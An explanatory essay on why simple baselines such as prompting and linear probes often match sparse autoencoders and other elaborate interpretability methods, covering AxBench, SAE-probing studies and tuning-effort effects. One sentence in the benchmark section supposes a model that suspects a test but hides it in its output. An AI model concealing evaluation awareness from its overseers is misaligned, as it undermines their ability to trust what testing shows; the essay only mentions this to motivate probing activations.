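# Why simple baselines keep matching elaborate alignment methods

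## The pattern to be explained, and one comparison in detail

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of it develops new methods for reading a model's internal state or changing its behavior. These methods vary widely in complexity. Writing an instruction into the model's input takes a minute. A more elaborate method is to train a second neural network that breaks the model's internal state into many thousands of components, then inspect the components and intervene on those that look relevant.

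A baseline is a plain method that researchers compare a proposed method against. An elaborate method adds machinery, such as a trained decomposition of a model's internals or a new training objective, and its proponents present it as better than plain methods. It is also a mechanistic method if it works by finding structure in the model's internal computation. Comparing it with a baseline shows how much of its performance comes from the machinery and how much a plain method would have achieved anyway. For example, if a mechanistic lie detector catches 95% of a model's false statements and a simple classifier trained on the same data also catches 95%, the machinery has not improved the detection rate.

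Outcomes like this are common enough that people who build elaborate methods now warn each other about them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is very easy to "get excited about building something complicated and then lose to baselines anyway". The team was admitting something unflattering about its own work, since it had spent much of 2024 on one such method and then cut back on it.

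A baseline can "match" an elaborate method by scoring higher, by tying statistically, or by reaching the same score with less work or compute. Two scores tie statistically when they differ by no more than they would if someone repeated the experiment with fresh examples. A tie normally counts in the baseline's favour because the elaborate method takes more work and compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists compute, researcher time, experimental complexity and slower iteration among the drawbacks of mechanistic analysis. A tie is less conclusive if the elaborate method offers something the score leaves out, such as an account of why the model behaved as it did.

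### Reading and changing a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, a couple of thousand long in a small model. These lists are the model's activations.

Two of the plain methods need no knowledge of activations. Prompting changes the model's behaviour through instructions in its input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$ instead of $W$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 (the length of each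 thin matrix's shorter side) adjusts 16,000.

Other plain methods use activations directly. A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on activations from labelled examples to detect a property. It learns one weight for each number in the activation and adds up the weighted numbers; a high total means the property is probably present. The weights form a direction in the space of activations. Difference-in-means is an even simpler way to find a direction. The researcher averages the activations on examples that contain a concept, then subtracts the average on examples that do not.

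A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main elaborate method in what follows, and its training uses no labels. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active "features" out of many. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, it computes

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

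where $x$ is the activation, $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$, which is the squared error of the copy plus a charge of $\lambda$ for every active feature. The charge is what makes the result sparse. The SAEs in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments have about 131,000 features. Each feature is one direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and it has no name when training ends. Usually a language model then reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a short verbal label for it.

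Any of these directions can also be used for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or fixing a direction in its activations as it runs. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Too small an $\alpha$ has no visible effect, and too large an $\alpha$ makes the model produce nonsense.

How useful an SAE is depends on what the investigator already knows. A labelled task starts with a named concept and examples of it, while in a discovery task the investigator doesn't yet know what to look for. Barez and colleagues describe exploratory discovery as the purpose of SAEs, and call linear probes and other supervised methods "more direct instruments" once the concept is known.

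### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of both kinds on the same tasks, which no benchmark did directly at the time. It uses two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with roughly 2 and 9 billion weights, and tests two layers of each, which makes four settings. The test covers 500 concepts, each a short text description taken from the label of an SAE feature. This gives the SAE something of an advantage, because it already has a feature that supposedly stands for each concept. The methods that learn from labelled data received 144 training examples per concept.

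AxBench has two parts. In concept detection, a method reads a text and scores how likely it is to contain a given concept. In steering, a method has to make the model include the concept in its answer to an instruction that may be unrelated to the concept.

The prompting baseline for steering takes some preparation. For each concept, a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, writes a prompt telling Gemma to bring the concept into its answer. This prompt goes before the instruction. In a re-run of this baseline, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports an average prompt length of 93 tokens. Processing those tokens takes far less compute than training an SAE, although the model has to process them again with every request.

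GPT-4o-mini is also the judge. According to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which reuses the benchmark's concepts, the leaderboard uses ten fixed instructions and answers of 128 tokens. For the methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half. The judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it responds to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score for the answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

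$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction asks how to cook rice. A fluent answer that explains the cooking well but mentions a pitcher once, awkwardly, might get 1 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency. The harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little under the ordinary average of 1.67. If an equally good answer about rice never mentioned baseball, its ratings would be 0, 2 and 2. The ordinary average would still be 1.33, two thirds of the maximum, but the harmonic mean is 0, because the denominator grows without limit as any rating approaches zero. An answer full of baseball but without grammar also gets 0. A method therefore earns no points when its steering is too weak to bring in the concept or so strong that it ruins the grammar, and it scores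 only on answers that pass all three checks.

These are the main results, averaged over the four settings. The figures come from Wu and colleagues and from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
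| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

On steering, prompting scores more than five times as high as the SAE. Each answer gets three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. It scores 0 if any rating is zero, and otherwise 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The SAE's average of 0.165 is therefore only possible if at least 83% of its answers got a zero on at least one check. The same arithmetic puts prompting's failure rate between 10% and 56%. The SAE's low score thus comes from complete failures on individual checks, rather than from answers that were slightly worse across the board.

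Detection is measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen text containing the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two texts with the concept, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two texts without it. There are four ways to pair a text with the concept and a text without it, and the detector orders all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.5), so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Difference-in-means, at 0.942, orders about 6 pairs in 100 wrongly, while the SAE, at 0.695, orders about 30 wrongly.

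Difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 are at the top of the detection column, with scores within 0.004 of each other. It is sensible to treat them as tied and use difference-in-means, which requires the least computation because it needs only two averages and a subtraction.

When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose which SAE feature to read, instead of relying on its verbal label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE's dictionary therefore often contained a usable feature, and much of the difficulty in detection was finding it. The same change did not improve steering. The linear probe had nearly the best detection score in the table but the worst steering score. A direction that can be used to detect a concept may therefore not be useful for making the model produce it.

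Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1 (Rank-1 Representation Finetuning), which learns a single direction per concept from the labelled examples, so AxBench is not a neutral comparison. They describe the method as competitive on both tasks while keeping interpretability advantages that prompting lacks. Their stake in ReFT-r1 should, if anything, have raised its results. That makes prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 more believable, but the SAE's place below ReFT-r1 deserves somewhat more suspicion.

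Prompting's score also held up when *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* re-ran it on the larger Gemma model and got 1.079, compared with the original 1.075. By April 2026, after more than a year of open competition, the best elaborate entry on the steering leaderboard, HyperSteer, had roughly matched a 93-token prompt. It was the one entry above prompting, with an average of 0.917, but it has results for only two of the four settings, and prompting averages 0.903 on those two. Its lead in the larger model is 0.016. The re-run reports a standard deviation of 0.23; if that is the spread over 500 concepts, the uncertainty on each average is about 0.01, and that lead is too small to show which method is better.

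### Four explanations

At least four explanations fit a table like this one, and all of them could be true of the same result. The importance of each depends on how much it explains of the 0.729-point gap between prompting and the SAE on steering, or of the 0.247-point gap between difference-in-means and the SAE on detection.

Unequal tuning could explain the pattern if the method with the larger tuning budget (the number of configurations people try and the effort they spend getting a method to work well) tends to score higher regardless of its merits. If so, early papers overrated elaborate methods because researchers tuned their own method and left the baseline on default settings. AxBench may then have underrated SAEs by using their features off the shelf. Scores on these concepts do depend on the set-up. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* tried four learning rates for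 LoRA on the smaller Gemma model and reports 0.914. Its instructions and answer lengths differ from the leaderboard's, so that score isn't directly comparable to the 0.615 in the table, but it is a reason not to treat 0.615 as a fixed property of LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen report SAE scores close to LoRA's after choosing features differently, though still behind prompting.

Benchmarks may reward only what simple methods already capture, so an elaborate method's other abilities don't affect its score. AxBench is a labelled task throughout. It supplies the concept's name, which is all that prompting needs, and 144 examples, which are plenty for difference-in-means. The concepts are also visible enough in the wording that even a word-count baseline detects them well. On this view, AxBench also gives little scope to an SAE's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions (here, those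 with few active features). Such a preference can help when data are scarce or when the test differs from training, but neither condition is prominent in AxBench.

Publication incentives could also be responsible. A new method usually has to beat something to get published, so its first reported margin tends to be flattering and later checks tend to shrink it. The low scores in the table would then be a correction. Most of these methods came to AxBench from papers that had proposed or promoted them, and their ranking would be surprising mainly because those papers had made them look too good. A related bias may affect what researchers choose to work on. Google DeepMind's team reports that interpretability researchers, including the team's own members, feel a strong pull towards "fancy" techniques.

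Mechanistic methods may have real limits. The structure they find may be incomplete, or the model may not use it to produce its behaviour, and in either case neither more tuning nor a fairer test would close the gap. The table offers some support for this, since the SAE and difference-in-means both steer with one direction at the same layer and the SAE's direction does worse. But replacing the SAE feature with the difference-in-means direction recovers only 0.074 of the 0.729 points between the SAE and prompting, about a tenth. ReFT-r1, which also learns a single direction but trains it on labelled examples, recovers about half. The other half is the gap between prompting and ReFT-r1, the best single direction in the table, so it cannot be a fault of SAEs in particular.

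## The case that unequal tuning effort explains it

Researchers who propose a method usually spend months getting it to work. They try different learning rates, layers and loss terms, and keep whatever helps. Near the end they add a baseline to the results table, often run only once with default settings. If the method's advantage comes from this difference in effort, it should disappear once someone tunes the baseline as thoroughly.

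Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. When a new method scores suspiciously low, its inventors look for a bug. When the baseline scores low, they have the result they hoped for and less reason to look. The view also fits the usual order of events, in which the paper that introduces a method reports a clear gain and the gain shrinks when other people repeat the comparison. (Selection by journals would produce the same order, so the order alone doesn't favour this explanation.)

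### What extra tries are worth

Suppose two methods are equally good, in the sense that their scores have the same distribution over configurations: normal, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A team tries 50 configurations of its own method and 5 of the baseline, and reports the best of each. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one configuration scores at most $v$, then the probability that all $n$ of them score at most $v$ is $F(v)^n$. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) uses this fact to derive the expected best score. For normal scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ tries lies above the average by

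$$\sigma e_n, \qquad e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The value of $e_n$ is 1.16 for 5 tries and 2.25 for 50, which is half the expected distance between the highest and lowest draw in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The team will therefore report a gain of about (2.25 − 1.16) × 2 = 2.2 points, although neither method is better.

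The first few tries help the most. Going from 1 configuration to 5 adds 2.3 points, going from 5 to 50 adds 2.2, and going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.5. A baseline run once is 4.5 points behind a rival with 50 tries, and giving the baseline ten tries would close about two thirds of that gap. The gain from tuning is proportional to $\sigma$, so tuning matters a lot for methods that are sensitive to their settings and hardly at all for a method like difference-in-means, which has few settings.

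In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed that papers report the expected best score as a function of the number of configurations tried, because the ranking of models can depend on that number. A small model can look better than a large one after a short search and worse after a long one.

### Better settings and lucky ones

The 2.2-point gain may come from settings that really are better, for instance a learning rate that suits the method. The winning configuration then stays ahead on fresh test data, and anyone who copies the settings gets the same gain. The team is still wrong to credit the method, since the same search would have raised the baseline just as much.

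But the configurations' scores may differ only because of noise, such as the random starting weights or the particular examples in the test set. If the team then picks the winner on the same data it reports, it is picking the luckiest run, and the expected advantage on fresh data is zero. In most searches, real differences and noise both affect the scores. If the scores are normally distributed and half of the variance between configurations is real and half is noise, the expected advantage falls by half, from 2.2 points to 1.1.

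Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much luck adds to a score when the configuration is chosen on the test data. They trained 36,000 models, running 30 searches of 30 random configurations for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. After each search, they picked the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, then compared their test scores. Picking on the test data added 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small paraphrase-detection task. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches, both methods picked the same configuration, so there was no gain. When the team scored the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 new images, the advantage disappeared, as expected if it came from luck.

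The ranking of the eight architectures stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two only one pair of neighbours swapped places. All the architectures had the same 30 tries, so this is reassuring only for comparisons in which every method gets the same search. Someone who spends months adjusting a method by hand while watching its test score could also overfit more than this random search did. Still, if luck in one search adds between 0.1 and 1.5 points, gaps much larger than that mostly come from better settings or better methods.

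### A reversal inside one team

The SAE-probing project shows both kinds of advantage, and the same people who reported the advantage later reported that it had gone. The project began as a two-week sprint in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. On the forum LessWrong, Subhash and Josh (Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels) published the first results under the title *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*

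An SAE probe is a linear probe trained on SAE features. It uses only the features whose average activity differs most between the two classes (about 100 in the post), instead of the roughly 3,500 numbers in an activation. Researchers hoped that a small set of meaningful features would be a useful inductive bias when labels are few or unreliable, because it leaves less room to overfit.

On more than 60 yes-or-no classification datasets, SAE probes beat the best of five baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When Subhash and Josh flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. Their baselines weren't obviously weak, since for the comparisons across training sizes they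 chose the best of the five by test score, which they described as cheating in the baselines' favour.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, extended the work to 113 datasets and reached the opposite conclusion. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting the phrase "living room". They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

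The paper asks whether a practitioner who already has these five methods gains anything from SAE probes. For each dataset, the team picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this once with the five baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then tried four conditions that should suit SAEs better:

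- scarce data, with 2 to 1,024 training examples
- class imbalance, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- covariate shift, where the test texts differ from the training texts, for example in language (8 datasets)

Adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes brought no improvement on average when data were scarce or classes were imbalanced. Validation data are misleading under label noise and covariate shift, so in those settings the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better under label noise and often did worse under covariate shift.

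Part of the SAE probes' early advantage was luck. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh recall being excited about wins on some very noisy datasets, which appeared when they took the highest test score. When they had to choose by validation score, they couldn't reliably tell in advance whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better. A fairer way of choosing between methods accounts for this part of the reversal, without any improvement to the baselines.

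The effort explanation applies more directly to probes that read a whole text. The main experiments use only the activation at the last token. An earlier Anthropic study had taken each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and reported a slight advantage over a baseline that did the same with the raw activations. But the highest value of a raw activation number means little, because concepts generally don't line up with single numbers, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly. They built a better one, an attention-based probe, which computes

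$$\sum_t w_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The direction $v$ scores each token for the property, as in an ordinary linear probe. The direction $q$ sets how much each token counts, and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. The probe learns both directions from the labelled examples, so it can find the two or three words that matter in a long text.

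SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Reading the whole text raised this to 19.6% when the baselines still saw only the last token. Adding the attention-based probe to the baselines cut the rate to 8.7%, which removed about 11 of the 17 percentage points that the SAE probes had gained. These rates come from few datasets. The experiment drew 60 at random, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the stronger baseline probably reversed about five wins.

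Logistic regression also reproduced the team's favourite SAE results. One SAE feature separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. This exposed a flaw in the dataset, whose ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. At Nanda's suggestion, the team then ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. Logistic regression also found the mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a widely used grammar dataset, that an SAE feature had first revealed. Subhash and Josh still found this kind of work considerably easier with SAEs, because a public website already has descriptions of the features.

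They report that the improvements disappeared whenever they "tried hard to find a strong baseline method". They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes it unlikely that they neglected the SAE side. In the whole-text tests, a new baseline design removed the SAEs' advantage. A longer search over the old baseline's settings might not have found that design, so "tuning effort" has to include designing a good baseline.

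Better baselines don't account for every disagreement in this literature. Another 2025 study reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but the probes used features from the whole text while the baselines used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the disagreement to this difference alone, because the two studies also differ in how they select features and in the classifiers they train. The survey recommends experiments that fix the model, layer, labels and tuning budget and vary one choice at a time.

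### The same method with better settings

Physics simulation offers a clearer test of tuning, because a team kept the method and the software and changed mainly the settings. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of simulations, from fluid mixing to exploding stars, on which researchers test neural networks that predict how a physical system develops. The paper introducing it reported results for four networks. Two are Fourier neural operators, the original FNO and a compressed version called TFNO, which process a physical field partly through its frequencies. The other two are convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring points. All four had little or no tuning and at most 12 hours of training per run. The paper presented the results as illustrations, but later papers used them as baselines to beat.

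In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tuned TFNO separately for each of 17 tasks, trying tens of configurations on each. They kept the 12-hour limit and gave the network one past time step, while the published versions had up to four. The retuned TFNO had lower error than both published operators on 15 of the 17 tasks. On the median task, the published TFNO's error was 4.6 times that of the retuned one. On a task about sound waves in a maze, the error fell from 0.506 to 0.023, on a scale where predicting the average everywhere scores 1. With a 36-hour limit and a new search, it fell to 0.005.

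Pincha and colleagues trained each chosen configuration only once, so the smallest differences could be noise, but a 22-fold difference in error between configurations is too large to be luck. A new network with one-tenth of the published maze error of 0.506 would still have done worse than the old network with better settings.

Pincha and colleagues retuned the TFNO, and it beat the best of all four published results on at least 10 tasks. But they did not retune the convolutional networks, so this result can't show that operators are better. They acknowledge this and ask that future comparisons give every method similar tuning effort. They also had a reason to tune the TFNO carefully, since one of them co-invented the Fourier neural operator.

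Baselines with poor scores seem to be common elsewhere in machine learning. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks such as molecules or citation links. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value already published for the same method on the same dataset. A low rate of outdated results could produce a percentage that high. The average paper contributes 31 results, so if one result in 30 were out of date, independently of the others, about 65% of papers would contain at least one. The best published value is also the best of many attempts, so it is partly luck. The size of the shortfalls is more worrying, because in 38.5% of cases, substituting the better published value would close at least half of the gap between the method and the best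 result on that dataset.

Tuning the baseline doesn't always change the winner. In an earlier study, TabICL v2, a neural network pretrained on tables of data, beat XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, by 9.2 points on an online-shopping dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) repeats the comparison under a somewhat different protocol. TabICL v2 led XGBoost with default settings by 6.1 points and the best tuned decision-tree method by 4.0, and it stayed ahead in all five splits of the data. Tuning the baseline and switching to a different tree library therefore explain about a third of the 6.1-point gap.

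### When the elaborate method gets less effort

Fourier neural operators are complex methods, but in The Well they served as baselines for other people's new networks and were tuned too little, as baselines usually are. The same can happen to SAEs when a critic downloads one, runs it with the most obvious settings and reports that it lost. Jørgensen and Hansen's higher SAE scores suggest that AxBench is open to this criticism.

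The complaint partly applies to the probing project too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main experiments on layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that the model might represent a concept with a few clear features at some other layer. At layer 20 an ordinary probe can still combine many numbers weakly related to the concept, which an SAE probe limited to a few features can't do. Someone replied that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but that they would be surprised if it made a big difference. Running every method at several layers would settle the question.

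The team also helped the SAEs by using test scores to decide which SAEs to use and how many features to give the probes. The baselines had 50 configurations (five methods with 10 settings each) and the SAEs had 60 (three SAE sizes, two numbers of features and 10 classifier settings). By the best-of-$n$ calculation, that difference has almost no effect on the best score.

This count also leaves out the great deal of tuning that an off-the-shelf SAE has already received from the people who trained it. But they tuned it to rebuild activations accurately from few features, which may not make it better for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs scored only slightly better at probing, a trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a newer design that clearly beats earlier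 SAEs on one standard benchmark but only marginally on the 113 probing datasets. SAE researchers have worked hard for several years, so a defender of the effort view has to argue that they worked towards the wrong target. Subhash and Josh take this possibility seriously and would like to see SAEs trained directly for useful tasks.

### Gaps that remain at similar effort

Unequal tuning effort can explain why an elaborate method's reported advantage disappears, but it has more trouble explaining why the method then loses. If SAE probes and ordinary probes were equally good and had similar tuning budgets, each should win on about half of the datasets. SAE probes won on 2.2% of them when both kinds of probe read only the last token, and on 8.7% when both could use the whole text. Unequal effort also has trouble explaining why prompting beat ReFT-r1, which is Wu and colleagues' own method.

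Some failures seem impossible to fix by tuning the probe. One SAE feature detects mentions of living rooms in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, its AUROC is 0.64, and the feature isn't active on the French phrase at all. No classifier setting can recover a signal that is missing from the input. Subhash and Josh attributed failures like this to SAEs being trained mainly on English text, so a better training set might fix this one, but that would require training a new SAE.

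*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, which rules out another possible explanation for SAEs' lower scores, that there were no correct features to find. Logistic regression recovers the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.974. The best SAE design reaches about 0.88. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the logistic regression used one ordinary set of training choices, while 0.88 is the peak score of the best of several SAE designs. The logistic regression did have the advantage of labels for two million activations, but that is separate from tuning.

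## The case that benchmarks favour plain methods

If ordinary probes still win when tuning budgets are similar, their advantage may come from the tasks. Most benchmarks for these methods specify the concept in advance, supply labelled examples of it, and score something a reader could see in the text. A prompt or a direction computed from the labels there already captures what the elaborate method was built to find, so the elaborate method adds little.

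### What a benchmark can give away

Naming the target concept in advance helps prompting more than it helps other methods. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models bring up ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco. To steer with an SAE, they had to find a feature with the right label and rely on that label being accurate. A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to be about beans. Linear probes and steering vectors required pairs of contrasting sentences. For prompting, they told the model to talk about the topic, which gave the best combination of raising the topic and staying coherent. But a researcher can write such a prompt only if they already know which topic to target.

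Labels help linear probes and difference-in-means. One dataset in Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study consists of names, and the task is to pick out the basketball players. With enough labelled names, logistic regression can search the activations directly for whatever separates players from other people. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an SAE can only lose information here. Its features $z$ are computed from the activation $x$, so for any label $y$

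$$I(z;y) \le I(x;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The best possible classifier on $x$ is therefore at least as good as the best possible classifier on $z$. Logistic regression isn't the best possible classifier, though. It can only draw a flat boundary through the activations, while SAE features switch off below a threshold and so allow other shapes. When labels are few, a useful inductive bias could also outweigh the lost information. The inequality makes wins for SAE probes unlikely when labels are plentiful, but it doesn't rule them out.

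Labels are also cheap for any concept that someone can describe. In AxBench, a language model wrote the training examples for about $0.008 per concept, by Wu and colleagues' estimate. This approach only works for behaviours that someone has already thought of.

Access to a model's activations is less valuable when the evidence is visible in its output. For their ten simple topics, Bhalla and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the topic word appeared in the output, which anyone can check without looking inside the model. If a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it, its activations may contain evidence that its text lacks. Counting words would miss that evidence, but a linear probe might find it, since it reads activations as an SAE does. An SAE would therefore have an advantage over a probe only if the evidence were hidden and labels for training the probe were missing or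 scarce.

### How far word counts go

Word counts are nearly sufficient for AxBench's detection test. A logistic regression that uses only the word counts of a text, without the model's activations, has an average AUROC of 0.914. That is 0.414 above chance, or 94% of difference-in-means' improvement over chance.

The way Wu and colleagues built the data helps explain this. They took the concepts from labels of SAE features, which they say lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. The genres also differ. For a programming concept, the positive examples answer coding instructions, but only 15% of the instructions behind the ordinary negatives are about code. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the word counter exploits statistical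 biases in machine-written text. They also added harder negatives to the test data, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense. These are harder to identify by style or genre, and the word counter still reached 0.914.

The test is so easy that the word counter scores close to the maximum, so no elaborate method can beat it by much. That doesn't explain why the SAE scored far lower, at 0.695, since it was tested on the same texts. Most of that shortfall comes from a lack of labels, since choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples closed 90% of its gap to difference-in-means. Some of this gain may come from features that respond to GPT-4o-mini's style instead of the concept, which would fit the finding that these features were no better for steering.

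### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers who make this argument generally accept that SAEs lose on labelled tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda described what his team at Google DeepMind learned when it began testing SAEs on concrete tasks. SAEs were "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses about what was happening in a system, but when the team already knew roughly which concept it wanted to detect or manipulate, SAEs lost to "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes".

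Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, describing the concept as an input to detection and steering but the output of discovery. If a researcher wants to know which themes make people click on a headline, an SAE can supply a long list of candidates to check against the clicks. Plain supervised methods need someone to propose the themes first.

They also explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature for protests is active on only 60% of the headlines about protests. It would miss 40% of them as a detector, but it could still lead a researcher to the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks. The researcher can then label every headline by whether it is about protests and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

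The argument is plausible, but it still needs testing on new results, because Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the existing results were in. They sorted a handful of published studies into losses on known concepts and successes on unknown ones. Rajiv Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors, also led the main study among the successes.

### The ability behind a short prompt

Prompting has another advantage besides naming the concept. A prompt is simple to write, but it works because developers have already trained the model, at great expense, to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen say the prompting baseline "can seem unfair" for this reason. They describe steering with SAE features, by contrast, as controlled damage to the model. Peng and colleagues also attribute prompting's success to instruction training, which easily covers a request to mention a concept in an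 answer.

Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the prompting baseline on GPT2-small, an early model without instruction training, although they could still apply SAEs, probes and steering vectors. GPT2-small is also much smaller than their other models, so the lack of instruction training may not be the only reason.

AxBench's steering scores show the same dependence when broken down by model. These are averages over the two layers that Wu and colleagues tested in each:

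| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On the smaller model, prompting only ties with LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning that trains small edits to the activations. On the larger model, prompting improves by half, and no other method in the table improves nearly as much. If the larger model simply wrote better text, the other methods should have improved too.

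If prompting had scored 0.71 on both models, as it did on the smaller one, its average lead over the SAE would have been 0.55 points instead of 0.73. The larger model's greater ability to use a prompt therefore accounts for about a quarter of the lead. This figure is rough because AxBench uses different concepts for the two models. It probably also underestimates what instruction training contributes, since the smaller model had that training too.

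Steering methods can make use of similar training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suggest that steering lagged because its training ignored the preference signals that developers use to shape instruction-following models. The usual objective just makes a reply containing the concept more likely. Their method, RePS, trains on pairs: for each instruction $x$, a reply $y^c$ with the concept and an ordinary reply $y$. The main part of its objective is to minimise

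$$\log(1+e^{-\Delta}), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y\mid x)$$

where $p$ is the steered model's probability and $|y|$ is the length of a reply in tokens. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the reply with the concept unlikely. Minimising this expression teaches the steered model to prefer the reply with the concept. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, RePS beat steering trained with the usual objective and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting, though it didn't close it.

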